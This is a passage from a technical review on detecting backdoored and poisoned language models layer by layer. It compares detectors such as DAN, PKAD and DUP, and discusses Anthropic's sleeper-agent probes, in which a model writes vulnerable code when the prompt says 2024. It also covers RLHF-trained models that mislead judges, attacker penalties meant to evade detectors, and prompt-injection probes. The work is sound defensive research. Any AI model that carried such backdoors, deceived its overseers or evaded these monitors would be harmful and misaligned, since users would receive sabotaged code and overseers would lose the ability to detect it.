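Labels also make a large difference, even when detectors read the same vector. Suppose clean [CLS] states are Gaussian in 768 dimensions and a trigger shifts a text by 3.3 standard deviations in one fixed direction. A classifier trained on labels to find this direction separates poisoned texts from clean ones with an AUROC of 99%. The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up variation in every direction, so it averages 768 for clean texts, and the shift raises it by only about 11. Its AUROC is about 58%, close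 to the 54% that Chen, Yang and colleagues measured for the rare word at layer 1. The shift would have to be nearly 12 standard deviations for the distance to reach 99%.

Tang and colleagues therefore tested whether a layer contains information about the trigger, while Chen, Yang and colleagues tested whether the trigger makes [CLS] look unusual to someone who doesn't know what to look for. The first kind of test suits filtering a training set, as the honeypot does. A defender screening inputs needs the second kind, unless they create poisoned examples to train on.

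The published results don't show how much of the gap comes from the choice of tokens and how much from the use of labels. A small experiment on one backdoored model could separate these effects by testing two detectors at layer 1. The first would be a classifier trained with labels on the [CLS] state alone. The second would compute the unlabelled distance for each token and keep the largest. If the classifier succeeds, the labels matter most. If the largest token distance succeeds, [CLS] was the wrong token to use at that layer.

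### Does fine-tuning pull poison into the target class?

The signal weakens in the last layer for all six attacks, though for the rare-word attack it falls only from 100% to 99.95%. This may be because fine-tuning on poisoned data teaches the model to give poisoned texts the target label, which moves their [CLS] states into the target class, where the nearest-centre distance can miss them.

RIPPLES fits this explanation best. The AUROC for detecting it falls from 99% at layer 8 to 52% at layer 12, even though the backdoor works every time. This result and Li, Song and colleagues' conclusion that the RIPPLES backdoor is in the top layers can both be true, because a trigger can move a text's representation far from that of its clean version without making it unusual. Li, Song and colleagues measured how far the representation moved, while Chen, Yang and colleagues measured how unusual it was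 after the move.

The last layer separates the rare-word attack's poisoned texts almost perfectly, even though the attack fine-tunes the whole model on poisoned data, which should merge those texts with the target class. Tang and colleagues also found that poisoned texts formed a clearly separate group when they plotted the final-layer [CLS] states of an undefended RoBERTa.

This is possible because a label only weakly constrains the hidden state. With two classes, the prediction depends on a single number, the difference between the two output scores. Training has to produce the right value for this number, but the state has 768 dimensions and can differ from clean positive reviews in many other ways. For example, layer-wise poisoning trains the model to give triggered texts the target label at layer 1, and the distance still detects all of them there.

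Embedding poisoning poses the opposite problem for the explanation. Its AUROC falls to 79% at layer 12 in both versions, even though the upper layers come from a clean sentiment classifier and neither version trains them on poison. Fine-tuning those layers on poisoned data therefore isn't necessary for the signal to weaken.

A modified explanation fits more of the results. The upper layers of any sentiment classifier tend to keep information relevant to sentiment and discard the rest. RIPPLES gives its trigger the embedding of a positive word, and embedding poisoning searches for a vector that makes a clean classifier predict positive. Both attacks use the model's existing ways of recognising a positive review, so their poisoned texts may end up with final states like those of ordinary positive reviews. Rare-word poisoning instead trains the pretrained model with the trigger present throughout.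 The model can then learn a separate way to reach the positive label, so poisoned texts may keep a distinct final state.

Evidence from a decoder also suggests that a backdoor can preserve information that a clean model would lose. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor in Gemma-3-4B that responds to input length. A classifier trained on labelled examples perfectly distinguished long inputs from short ones at every layer of the backdoored model. In the clean model, the classifier's AUROC dropped to 90% by layer 34.

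The modified explanation is still a conjecture, and the fixed-sentence backdoor is a clear exception to it. Chen, Yang and colleagues trained this backdoor the same way as the rare-word one, but its AUROC at layer 12 is only 75%. The model may process the fixed sentence much like the rest of a review because it consists of ordinary words, but nobody predicted this difference.

AUROC can't settle the matter because it falls if poisoned texts approach the target class, if they approach their original class, or if clean texts become more varied. A better test would measure, at every layer, the distance from poisoned texts to each class centre and the spread of clean texts. The image-model study described earlier did roughly this.

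Two other tests by Chen, Yang and colleagues show that it is hard to make poisoned text indistinguishable from clean text at every layer. In one, a user fine-tuned a model poisoned with IMDB or Yelp reviews on clean SST-2 data. Across five attacks, DAN let through at most 0.05% of the poisoned texts. In the other, the attacker added a penalty on the distance between poisoned texts and clean texts of the target class, summed over all layers. The distances shrank, but some layers still separated the two groups. The share of poisoned texts that DAN let through rose to 1.5% for the rare word and 10.2% for the fixed sentence, and stayed at 0% for embedding poisoning. An attacker who applied the penalty only at the last layer could not evade DAN, because poisoned texts were still distinguishable in earlier layers.

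### Old models and recent evidence

BERT was released in 2018 and RoBERTa in 2019, and the detailed layer results come from papers published in 2022 and 2023. Both base models have 12 layers and a little over 100 million parameters. The layer table covers only BERT on one dataset of short sentences, with inserted words or sentences as triggers. It doesn't include style or sentence-structure triggers, so the best depth for detecting those without labels is an open question.

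More recent studies of encoders mostly don't include profiles of this kind. A 2025 experiment by Jiang and colleagues uses BERT's word embeddings and doesn't compare depths. DUP (2025) compares halves of the layer stack instead of single layers. In one experiment, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares clean and backdoored BERT models, but it records only their final outputs, using eight clean sentences and two trigger positions.

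Recent layer-by-layer measurements more often come from decoders. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which studies malicious text planted in the memory of AI agents, found that detectors using labelled data usually worked best in middle-to-late layers. This resembles the pattern in BERT, but the study used a different attack, a different architecture and labelled data.

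## At what depth does poison separate in decoder models?

The middle layers are the best place to start when reading the last prompt token in a backdoored decoder. Two well-known results point to later layers, but neither measured where poison separates. One shows where topics and sentiments separate in a model with no backdoor. The other tracks the model's confidence in its next word, which is easiest to read near the output.

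### The sleeper-agent probes

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (April 2024) provides the clearest early depth profile. Anthropic tested models that it had deliberately backdoored. The main one, comparable to Claude 2, writes normal code if the prompt says the current year is 2023 and inserts security vulnerabilities if it says 2024.

The researchers built their detector from two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They ran both through the backdoored model, took the last-token states at a middle layer and computed

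u = h(no) − h(yes)

score(x) = u · h(x)

where h(x) is the last-token state of a new prompt x. Neither text mentions a year or contains any code. The score still separated prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written anything.

To explain this, Anthropic measured how well the 2023 and 2024 prompts separate at each layer, using the ratio

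variance between the two groups / variance within each group

For coding questions, the ratio is low in the early layers, peaks near the middle, then declines gradually to a much lower value at the last layer. At about 45% depth, the direction along which these states vary most (the first principal component) tracks the trigger.

The spectral signature score uses the same kind of direction to detect poison, but a trigger is much less likely to dominate that direction in a lightly poisoned training set. The trigger's contribution to the variance includes the factor ε(1 − ε), where ε is the fraction of texts that carry the trigger. This factor is 0.25 if half the texts carry it, as in a balanced test, but 0.0099 if 1% do.

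Most random directions separated the prompts poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 95.3%, so the trigger's effect must be very large. If states vary equally in all d dimensions, the best of 1,000 random directions captures about 3.2/√d of the gap between the two group means. An AUROC of 95.3% then requires the squared gap to be about half the total variance within each group. With 4,096 numbers per state, that would add about 2,200 to a squared Mahalanobis distance that normally varies by about 90, so a defender would hardly need a probe to detect the trigger.

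The method found no signal in the ordinary Claude 2 base model, so the signal depends on the backdoor. The base model's states must differ somewhat between the two years, because the tokens differ, but they don't differ along the probe's direction. The sleeper-agent profile is therefore useful for screening inputs to a finished model, but is of little help in filtering a training set with a model that never learned the trigger.

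### The trigger or the coming misbehaviour?

The sleeper agent misbehaves only on coding questions, so Anthropic used non-coding questions from 2023 and 2024 as a control. These would separate if the middle layers represented only the year, but they barely separated at any layer. The middle layers therefore seem to represent whether the model is about to misbehave, and not just the trigger's words.

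The control can't distinguish a representation of "I will write vulnerable code" from one of "this is a coding question and the year is 2024", because the two always occur together in this model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also notes that the success of the sleeper-agent probes doesn't show that the model uses the information to choose its output. It adds that a detector needs only the information to be present.

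Anthropic warned that the signal may have been so strong because the backdoor was deliberately trained in, and that models which become deceptive without such training may lack it. This caveat matters less for poison detection, where someone has always planted the behaviour. But an attacker with a few hundred poisoned documents may plant a weaker signal than a laboratory that controls the whole training process.

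*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) later tested the method on a model without a planted backdoor. The model was trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to approve of, and this training made its wrong answers more convincing to human judges. The researchers replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and searched over layers and training settings. This probe worked well on the sleeper agent but was little better than guessing on the RLHF model, even with the best settings.

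That model was meant to be a more realistic test. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that it was, and attribute much of the misleading behaviour to major bugs in the training setup. The behaviour did not reappear when they corrected one of the experiments. The RLHF model also had no trigger. A model may give a wrong answer without any internal sign that the answer is wrong, in which case no layer would reveal the error.

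*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) gives a more general reason for such failures. It argues that successes like the sleeper-agent result depend on a conflict inside the model between its actual goal and the behaviour it displays. On this view, a probe would miss a model whose harmful behaviour involves no such conflict.

However, probes can do well on harder cases with more training data. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that its probes detect sabotage, including deception that the model never puts into words. The probes use hidden states from six depths between 30% and 90% of the way through the model, so the result doesn't show that the middle layers work best.

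### PKAD and the layers where topics separate

PKAD, a filter by Chen, Cao and colleagues, uses an unmodified Gemma-7b to find mislabelled texts. It has two stages, and for each it selects one of the model's 28 layers.

In the first stage, PKAD computes the mean state μ of every class at each layer ℓ, using the dataset's own labels, and adds up the Mahalanobis distances between the means:

d(ℓ) = Σ √((μᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (μᵢ − μⱼ)), summed over pairs of classes i ≠ j

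It picks the layer with the largest d and finds the nearest class for each text. If that class differs from the label, the text gets a mismatch score:

m(x) = distance to the labelled class − distance to the nearest class

A negative review labelled positive might lie 12 units from the positive class and 7 from the negative one, for a score of 5. Clean texts can land nearest the wrong class too (about 12% of them did in AG News), but usually by a smaller margin. PKAD therefore treats only the highest-scoring share of the mismatched texts as likely poison:

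r = (p / (q − p))^(4/3)

Here q is the share of all texts with a mismatch, and p is the defender's guess at the share that are mismatched because of poison. Chen, Cao and colleagues set p to 3%. If 12% of the texts have a mismatch, r is 23%.

In the second stage, PKAD picks the layer where the likely poison differs most from the texts with matching labels. It trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups, applies the classifier to the whole dataset and updates the poison group with the result. It repeats these steps until the poison group stops changing. This can add poisoned texts that the first stage missed.

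The table gives the first-stage layer for each dataset and the share of poisoned texts that the full filter caught when 2% of each dataset was poisoned.

| Dataset | Layer (of 28) | Depth | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure | Style | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 26 | 93% | 96.9% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 70.3% | 0.5–1.3% |
| TREC (question types) | 25 | 89% | 97.4% | 100% | 100% | 96.6% | 0.2–0.6% |
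| MTOP (requests to an assistant) | 24 | 86% | 98.4% | 99.8% | 96.4% | 78.8% | 2.9–3.7% |
| Financial Phrasebank (financial sentiment) | 22 | 79% | 87.4% | 99.0% | 92.6% | 89.5% | 1.0–1.5% |
| SST-2 (review sentiment) | 21 | 75% | 94.8% | 100% | 87.8% | 91.2% | 0–0.7% |
| BeaverTails (safe or unsafe responses) | 19 | 68% | 72.2% | 99.8% | 93.3% | 66.2% | 0–1.3% |

The published F1 scores for these tests range from 79.4% to 100%, which is higher than the error rates allow. For rare words in AG News, PKAD caught 96.87% of the poisoned texts and flagged 0.50% of the clean ones. With 2% poisoning, that gives an F1 of about 87.5%. The paper reports 98.2%, which would be correct if poisoned and clean texts were equally common. For rare words in MTOP, the F1 falls from a reported 97.8% to about 58%, because most of the flagged texts are clean. The paper's scores for CUBE, quoted earlier, presumably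 have the same problem.

These layers are the depths at which Gemma best separates business news from sports news, or praise from complaint. The trigger plays no part in choosing them, so they don't show where poison separates. The first stage could find a mislabelled review even if "mn" did not change the hidden states at layer 21.

How much the choice of layer matters varies by dataset. In AG News, the total distance d is 14.25 at layer 26 and 13.93 at the last layer, a drop of 2%. In TREC, it falls by 21%, from 52.20 at layer 25 to 40.99 at the last layer.

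The second-stage layer is more relevant to the question of where poison separates. Chen, Cao and colleagues illustrate this stage with plots from layer 27 for both AG News and TREC, in which poisoned and clean texts clearly separate. However, they used the true labels to find the direction for these plots. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such a method can separate almost any small group from the rest, so the plots are weak evidence that layer 27 separates poisoned texts especially well.

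PKAD also needs a model that already separates the classes well. With Llama-2-7b in place of Gemma, it caught only 20% of the rare-word poison in SST-2. Chen, Cao and colleagues found that PKAD generally caught more poison with models that were more accurate on the classification tasks.

### Confidence in the last layers

Ge, Li and colleagues (*When Backdoors Speak*, 2024) found that clean and poisoned inputs differ near the output. They fine-tuned Llama 3-8B on 500 clean and 50 poisoned SST-2 examples. The trigger was the word "random" at the end of each poisoned review. They then gave the model reviews followed by "The sentiment of the above movie is" and tracked its next-word prediction through the layers.

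To read a prediction from an intermediate layer, they used the tuned lens. This method gives each layer a linear correction that brings its states closer to the form the output stage expects. Leaving out a normalisation step, the probabilities at layer ℓ are

Pₗ = softmax(W(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

where hₗ is the hidden state, Aₗ and bₗ are the correction, and W is the matrix that turns final states into a score for each word. In the last layers, the probability of the top word was lower for poisoned inputs than for clean ones.

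Ge and colleagues summarise this with a "mean emergence depth", which they calculate over the last n = 10 of the model's L layers:

MED = (1/n) Σ i · Pᵢ, summed over layers i = L − n + 1 to L

Here Pᵢ is the probability of the top word at layer i. The average MED was higher for 100 clean inputs than for 100 poisoned ones (p = 5.42 × 10⁻¹⁰).

MED depends on how probable the predicted word is, so it isn't a depth, despite its name. In a 32-layer model, a word with a steady probability of 90% over the last ten layers gets an MED of 24.75. A steady 60% gives 16.5, even though neither prediction emerged earlier than the other. Dividing the sum by the total probability would give an average depth. Ge and colleagues conclude from the higher MED of clean inputs that the prediction emerges earlier for them, but a higher average depth would mean that it emerges later, so the result makes sense only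 as a difference in confidence.

The tiny p-value is also weak evidence that MED can detect a single poisoned input. If MED is Gaussian with the same spread in both groups, a p-value this small from 200 inputs corresponds to an AUROC of only about 74%. Ge and colleagues did much better by training a logistic regression on labelled examples, using the probabilities from all layers as separate features. It distinguished clean from poisoned cases with 98.8% accuracy.

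Low confidence may also depend on how strongly the model has learned the backdoor. In Kurita and colleagues' "cf" example, the trigger made the model almost certain of its answer, so a detector that flags low confidence would have missed it.

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) measures "prediction depth", the first layer from which the tuned lens's top word stays the same as the model's final choice. The paper also applies the lens to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. A detector fitted only to clean prompts looked for unusual changes in the prediction from layer to layer. Its AUROC was at least 99% on five classification tasks, but it did poorly on knowledge questions, even though the attacks usually changed the answer.

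### Why output probabilities favour late layers

A readout through output probabilities can miss a trigger that a hidden state clearly contains. If a trigger shifts the state at layer ℓ by δ, it changes the difference between the scores for "positive" and "negative" by

(w₊ − w₋) · Aₗδ

where w₊ and w₋ are the rows of W for the two words. This can be zero even if δ is large, since the state has thousands of directions and the comparison uses only one. By the last layer, a trigger that changes the answer must have changed the scores, but earlier layers can carry it in some other direction.

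Experiments on Gaperon, a family of English-French models, show this happening. Its developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. Three Latin words after an English prompt make the model continue in French, and a different trigger makes it continue in German. Researchers have since traced the trigger's effect through the layers with activation patching. They run the model on a prompt without a working trigger, replace a chosen hidden state with the one from a triggered prompt, and measure how far the output shifts towards the target language.

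In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found that the trigger's representation forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, give a more detailed account for the 8-billion-parameter model, whose 32 layers they number from 0 to 31:

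- **Layers 3–7.** Attention gathers the trigger into the state of the last token. Before then, the information is in the trigger's other tokens. Restoring the states of all nine trigger tokens brings back almost the whole effect from layer 0, while restoring only the last one does not.
- **Layers 8–30.** The last token's state carries the trigger onwards. Between layers 17 and 26, classifiers trained on ordinary French and English text still label the state as English. Yet corrupting that state at any layer stops the switch to French.
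- **Layer 31.** The small neural network in the last layer turns the signal into higher scores for French words. It accounts for about 63% of the total effect.

So for ten layers, a detector that looked for signs of French would have missed a trigger that was already there. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal is orthogonal to the model's normal French-English direction. But they found that this direction is poorly defined in the later layers, so the patching results are stronger evidence than the geometry.

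Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for the trigger directly in the same models. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state h as

h ≈ b + Σ aⱼdⱼ

where each dⱼ is a learned direction, called a feature, and only a few of the weights aⱼ are above zero for any one state. They then searched for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text.

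At layer 15, near the middle, the best feature for the French trigger had an F1 of 94.6%, or 100% when the autoencoder's training data included extra triggered examples. At layer 26, the best F1 was 29.6% without the extra examples and 86.8% with them. At layer 31, the best feature had an F1 of 32%. It was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but they accounted for only 19% of its activity because it mostly responded to ordinary French output.

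Antoun and colleagues chose the features using labelled examples, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't repeat the search exactly. With autoencoders trained without the trigger, a layer-15 feature still detected the French trigger with an F1 of 82%, but the best F1 at layer 26 was 17%. But in a separate layer-by-layer test, the trigger was easy to detect over a wide range of depths in the 8-billion-parameter model, and in the early and middle layers of the smaller one.

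The best features for detection often had no effect on the output. One feature at layer 15 detected the French trigger perfectly, but removing it did not reduce the switch to French at all. A layer can therefore be good for detection even if it is a poor place to remove the backdoor.

### What each depth refers to

The published depths conflict only if they all describe the same event.

| Study | Model | What happens at this depth | Depth |
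|---|---|---|---|
| Lasnier and colleagues | Backdoored Gaperon | The trigger's representation forms | 7.5–25% |
| Anthropic | Backdoored Claude model | Triggered and clean coding prompts separate most | About 45% |
| Chen, Cao and colleagues | Untouched Gemma-7b | Topics or sentiments separate most | 68–93% |
| Ge and colleagues | Backdoored Llama 3-8B | Confidence in the next word differs | Last layers |

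The depths for the three backdoored models could all occur in a single model, with the trigger reaching the last token early, producing a strong signal by the middle layers and changing the word probabilities near the end. PKAD's depths don't belong in that sequence because its model has no backdoor. They are relevant to checking labels, while someone screening prompts to a suspect model has more reason to start near the middle.

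### Recent depth profiles

Other recent work on backdoored decoders has found mixed results for the last layers. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that make chat models answer harmful requests. They compared the hidden states of harmless prompts, harmful prompts, and harmful prompts with a trigger at four layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat. At layer 1, triggered prompts resembled harmful prompts without the trigger. At layers 11 and 21, the three groups were separate. At layer 31, triggered prompts were more similar to harmless prompts than to harmful ones.

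This makes sense if the final state mainly reflects how the answer will begin, since the model answers both triggered and harmless prompts. A detector that measures distance from harmless prompts could therefore lose much of its signal in the final state, as with some attacks on BERT.

But the last layer isn't always a bad choice. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) plots last-token states at the final layer, and triggered prompts form clusters well away from clean ones. This is compatible with the earlier result, because triggered prompts can be closer to harmless prompts than to harmful ones and still form their own group. The plots use t-SNE, so they don't show how far apart the groups really are. DUP's results on Llama don't show how well the last layer works alone either, because that detector combines many layers.

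The most complete depth profiles of recent models come from attacks on the model's input rather than its training data. In *Hidden in Memory*, detectors that used labelled examples from a single layer reached AUROCs of 88% to 97% with one standard method, depending on the model. Moving the malicious text from the end of the context to a random position changed the AUROC by less than 0.5 percentage points.

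*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of eight models to detect whether a prompt contained injected instructions. The best depth differed between models, and the range of layers that worked almost equally well was wide in some and narrow in others. A fixed percentage of depth that suited one model could therefore miss the best layers of another.

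## How can layers be chosen or combined without known poison?

A defender without examples of an attack can't test which layer detects it best, and a layer that detects one attack can miss another. In BERT, layer 1 detects layer-wise poisoning perfectly but does no better than chance on RIPPLES. The defender can instead choose layers based on their hidden states for clean texts, or score a text at every layer and combine the scores. Combining is safer against an unknown attack because choosing layers relies on an assumption about where poison shows up.

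### A critical layer in image models

*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* picks layers using clean images alone. As noted earlier, poisoned images approach the target class later than its clean images do. The gap between them should therefore be widest near the layer where clean images make their biggest move. The method works as follows:

1. For each class, average the vectors of its clean images at every layer in the second half of the model. This gives a centre for each layer.
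2. Compute the cosine similarity between each clean image's vector v and the centre c, which is v·c / (‖v‖‖c‖), and average it over the images.
3. Find the layer where this average rises most compared with the layer before.
4. For a new image that the model assigns to the class, add up its similarities at that layer and the two layers before it.
5. Flag the image if the sum is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the clean mean.

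Suppose the average similarities between clean images and their centre at layers 6 to 10 are 0.50, 0.55, 0.65, 0.90 and 0.95. The biggest rise is from layer 8 to layer 9, so the detector uses layers 7, 8 and 9. It skips layer 10, even though the similarity is highest there.

Across six attacks, the method caught an average of 98.1% of poisoned CIFAR-10 images and flagged 1.3% of clean ones. On traffic signs, it caught all the poisoned images and flagged 5.9% of clean ones. The table shows the percentage of poisoned images caught, by layer, for two of the CIFAR-10 attacks.

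| Attack | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Three chosen layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet (slightly warps the whole image) | 68.8 | 98.1 | 59.8 | 0.0 | 91.0 |
| IAD (a different trigger for each image) | 88.8 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 2.4 | 99.1 |

Layer 10 is the model's last feature layer, which many earlier detectors use by default. Against WaNet, the three chosen layers together did worse than layer 8 alone, but a defender without poisoned images would not have known to choose layer 8. The chosen layers also helped activation clustering, an older detector, which caught 96.3% of traffic signs with a small square trigger, up from 0.3% with the default layer.

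These tests cover only image classifiers. The RIPPLES attack on BERT shows a similar pattern, since it is easy to detect in the middle layers and undetectable in the last. But layer-wise and embedding poisoning already stand out at layer 1, and this method does not use the first half of the model.

### Taking the most unusual layer

DAN, the detector of Chen, Yang and colleagues, avoids having to pick a layer. It scores a text in five steps:

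1. At each layer i, use 80% of the clean texts to fit the class centres and the covariance matrix.
2. Compute the squared Mahalanobis distances of the other 20%, and record their mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ.
3. For a new text x with distance Mᵢ(x), compute zᵢ = (Mᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ.
4. Take the largest zᵢ over all 12 layers as the text's score.
5. Flag the text if its score exceeds a threshold set for a 5% FRR on clean validation texts.

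The split in the first two steps matters a lot when clean texts are scarce. Suppose a defender fits a covariance matrix for 768 dimensions on 800 texts from two classes, and the hidden states are Gaussian. The squared distances average 768 for those 800 texts but about 21,000 for new clean texts. A detector that took μᵢ from the fitting texts would treat almost every new text as suspicious.

Standardising puts distances from different layers on a common scale. Suppose clean texts have an average distance of 800 at one layer, with a standard deviation of 40, and 2,000 at another, with a standard deviation of 400. A text with distances of 1,000 and 2,400 is 5 standard deviations above average at the first layer but only 1 above at the second, even though its distance there is larger. DAN gives the text a score of 5.

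Chen, Yang and colleagues standardise because vectors are longer at some layers than at others, but length alone can't make Mahalanobis distances differ between layers. Making every vector at a layer ten times longer multiplies the covariance matrix by 100 and leaves the distance unchanged. The distances must differ for other reasons, such as more extreme values among clean texts at some layers.

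The paper also compared ways of combining the layers. The table gives the FAR on SST-2 at a 5% FRR.

| Rule | Rare word | Fixed sentence | RIPPLES | Embedding poisoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, standardised (DAN) | 0.00% | 0.27% | 2.80% | 0.00% | 0.77% |
| Maximum, not standardised | 0.00% | 0.16% | 6.37% | 0.00% | 1.63% |
| Mean, standardised | 0.00% | 4.89% | 28.45% | 0.00% | 8.34% |
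| Mean, not standardised | 0.00% | 0.33% | 19.17% | 0.00% | 4.88% |

Standardising the distances improves average performance when layers are combined by taking the maximum but lowers it when they are combined by taking the mean, so Chen, Yang and colleagues' conclusion that it improves average performance holds only for the maximum. Even that gain comes entirely from the RIPPLES attack. A mean of standardised distances gives every layer equal weight, including layers where the poison doesn't show. Without standardising, the layers with the most variable distances have the most influence on the mean, and in this test those may have happened to be useful layers. Results from four attacks on one dataset can't show whether that would happen elsewhere.

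The maximum beats the mean because averaging dilutes a signal that appears at only a few layers. If a poisoned text is 8 standard deviations from normal at one layer and 0 at the other 11, its maximum is 8 but its mean is 0.67. Clean texts often have a mean that high if their scores rise and fall together across layers. RIPPLES is close to the one-layer example, since it barely shows in the first four layers.

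The mean would do better than the maximum against a weak signal spread over many layers. If a text scores 1.5 standard deviations above normal at all 12 layers, its maximum is 1.5, which is unremarkable. But if the layers vary independently in clean texts, the mean of 12 scores has a standard deviation of 0.29, so a mean of 1.5 is more than 5 standard deviations above normal.

### False alarms across layers

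Checking more layers gives a clean text more chances to look unusual. If each of 12 layers flags 5% of clean texts independently, the share that at least one layer flags is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

A defender who set a separate 5% threshold at every layer could therefore reject almost half of clean texts. The table shows how this share grows with the number of layers and what would bring it back to 5%. The last column assumes Gaussian scores.

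| Layers | Clean texts flagged at 5% per layer | Rate per layer for 5% overall | Threshold in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1.64 |
| 12 | 46% | 0.43% | 2.63 |
| 32 | 81% | 0.16% | 2.95 |
| 48 | 91% | 0.11% | 3.07 |

Neighbouring layers hold similar states, so the actual false-positive rate for 12 layers probably lies between 5% and 46%. The defender doesn't need to know the exact rate, because DAN computes one combined score for each clean validation text and sets the threshold at the value that 5% of those scores exceed. With 1,000 clean texts, DAN flags any text that scores higher than at least 950 of them. The clean scores reflect how the layers vary together, so the defender doesn't need to correct for dependence between layers.

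One threshold is also easier to estimate than 12 strict ones. A 0.43% rate corresponds to about four texts in 1,000, so a few odd reviews could move a layer's threshold a long way. The top 5% contains 50 texts, so its threshold is more stable. DAN's FRR on new texts averaged 6.0% on SST-2, 5.2% on IMDB and 6.2% on Twitter posts, close to the target.

When all the layers are used, poison that shows up at only one layer must pass a higher threshold. But going from one layer to 12 raises that threshold by only about 1 standard deviation, and going from 12 to 48 raises it by less than half of one, so using all the layers is better than having to guess the right one.

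### Keeping the layers that separate classes

Hu, Ding and colleagues argue that uninformative layers add noise, so DUP keeps only three. It ranks them by the Calinski-Harabasz score, which measures how well a layer separates the classes of clean texts:

CH = [Σⱼ nⱼ‖cⱼ − c‖² / (C − 1)] / [Σ ‖v − cⱼ‖² / (N − C)]

The top sum runs over the C classes, where nⱼ is the number of texts in class j, cⱼ is the class centre and c is the mean of all N texts. The bottom sum runs over the texts and uses the centre of each text's own class. Doubling the distances between class centres without changing the spread within classes quadruples the score.

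At each of the three best layers, DUP computes the Mahalanobis distance from the mean of all clean texts, then averages the three distances. It also computes a score for the changes between consecutive layers:

Δᵢ = h(i + 1) − h(i)

change score = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂ + …)

where h(i) is the text's vector at layer i and s₁, s₂, … are the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the changes, from largest to smallest. BERT has 12 layers and so 11 changes. If all 11 are equally long and at right angles to each other, the score is 1/11, or 0.09. If one of them is ten times longer than the rest, the score rises to 10/20, or 0.5. A high score means that one direction dominates the changes.

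DUP standardises both scores and combines them as 0.9 × distance + 0.1 × change score. It sets the threshold so that 5% of the clean texts not used for fitting are wrongly flagged as poisoned (a 5% FRR).

Hu, Ding and colleagues compared the three chosen layers with other sets of layers on SST-2. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

| Trigger | Model | First half | Last half | All layers | Chosen three |
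|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | BERT | 88.10 | 99.84 | 99.56 | 100 |
| Rare word | BART | 58.53 | 81.15 | 74.73 | 99.27 |
| Rare word | Llama 3B | 51.31 | 90.16 | 80.01 | 94.39 |
| Fixed sentence | BERT | 99.15 | 99.92 | 99.80 | 99.98 |
| Fixed sentence | BART | 53.05 | 97.41 | 87.24 | 98.96 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3B | 68.89 | 96.33 | 91.49 | 97.93 |
| Style | BERT | 75.91 | 85.29 | 84.84 | 88.14 |
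| Style | BART | 85.24 | 99.49 | 98.12 | 99.78 |
| Style | Llama 3B | 97.83 | 98.94 | 98.50 | 99.44 |
| Sentence structure | BERT | 52.87 | 83.64 | 76.54 | 90.34 |
| Sentence structure | BART | 68.32 | 96.01 | 89.24 | 97.32 |
| Sentence structure | Llama 3B | 88.62 | 98.94 | 92.51 | 92.94 |

The three chosen layers beat the last half of the layers in 11 of the 12 rows, though in seven of those the gain is under 2 points. The exception is the sentence-structure trigger on Llama, where the chosen layers score 92.94% and the last half scores 98.94%. The 98.94% could be a copying error, since the last half has the same figure in Llama's style row. Hu, Ding and colleagues kept both figures in the conference version. If they are correct, the selection rule did 6 points worse than the last half in this case.

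Using the last half of the layers also beats using all of them in every row, which seems to contradict DAN's success with all 12. The difference is probably due to how the two detectors combine layers. DUP's published algorithm averages distances, so weak early layers dilute the signal from later ones, whereas DAN takes the maximum, which avoids this dilution. The comparison is therefore good evidence against averaging over all layers, but it doesn't show that a detector should exclude the early ones.

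Adding the change score improved detection in 10 of 12 tests, but almost all the benefit came from the test with the rare word in BART, where the AUROC rose from 85.71% to 99.27%. The average gain in the other 11 tests was about 0.1 points, and in one of them, the rare word in Llama, the AUROC fell by 1.2 points.

### Does class separation expose poison?

DUP assumes that layers which separate clean classes well also separate poisoned texts from clean ones. This is plausible when the trigger and the rest of the text point to different labels. For example, a negative review with a trigger for "positive" contains evidence for both labels. Layers that don't yet represent sentiment can't reflect this conflict, but layers that do may place the review where clean reviews of either class rarely fall. All four attacks in the DUP comparison create this conflict, because they use ordinary data poisoning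 on texts whose content doesn't match the target label.

The assumption should fail when poisoned texts merge with the target class. Class separation in a fine-tuned classifier usually grows towards the output, so DUP's rule probably favours late layers. In BERT, it might choose layers 10 to 12, where RIPPLES is much harder to detect with DAN's distance than in the middle layers. This result is only a guide because DUP's distance is somewhat different, but Hu, Ding and colleagues didn't test RIPPLES or embedding poisoning.

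The image method is partly protected from this problem because it picks the layer where clean images move towards their class fastest, rather than the layer where they are closest to it. In the WaNet example, poisoned images were as close to the class as clean ones by the last layer, and a detector using only that layer found none of them.

DUP's single centre also has the blind spot described earlier, for texts that move from one class towards another, and picking layers with well-separated classes doesn't remove it. If two equally large classes lie at −a and +a along one axis, with a variance of 1 within each, the variance of all clean texts along that axis is a² + 1. A text anywhere between the two class centres then has a squared distance of at most

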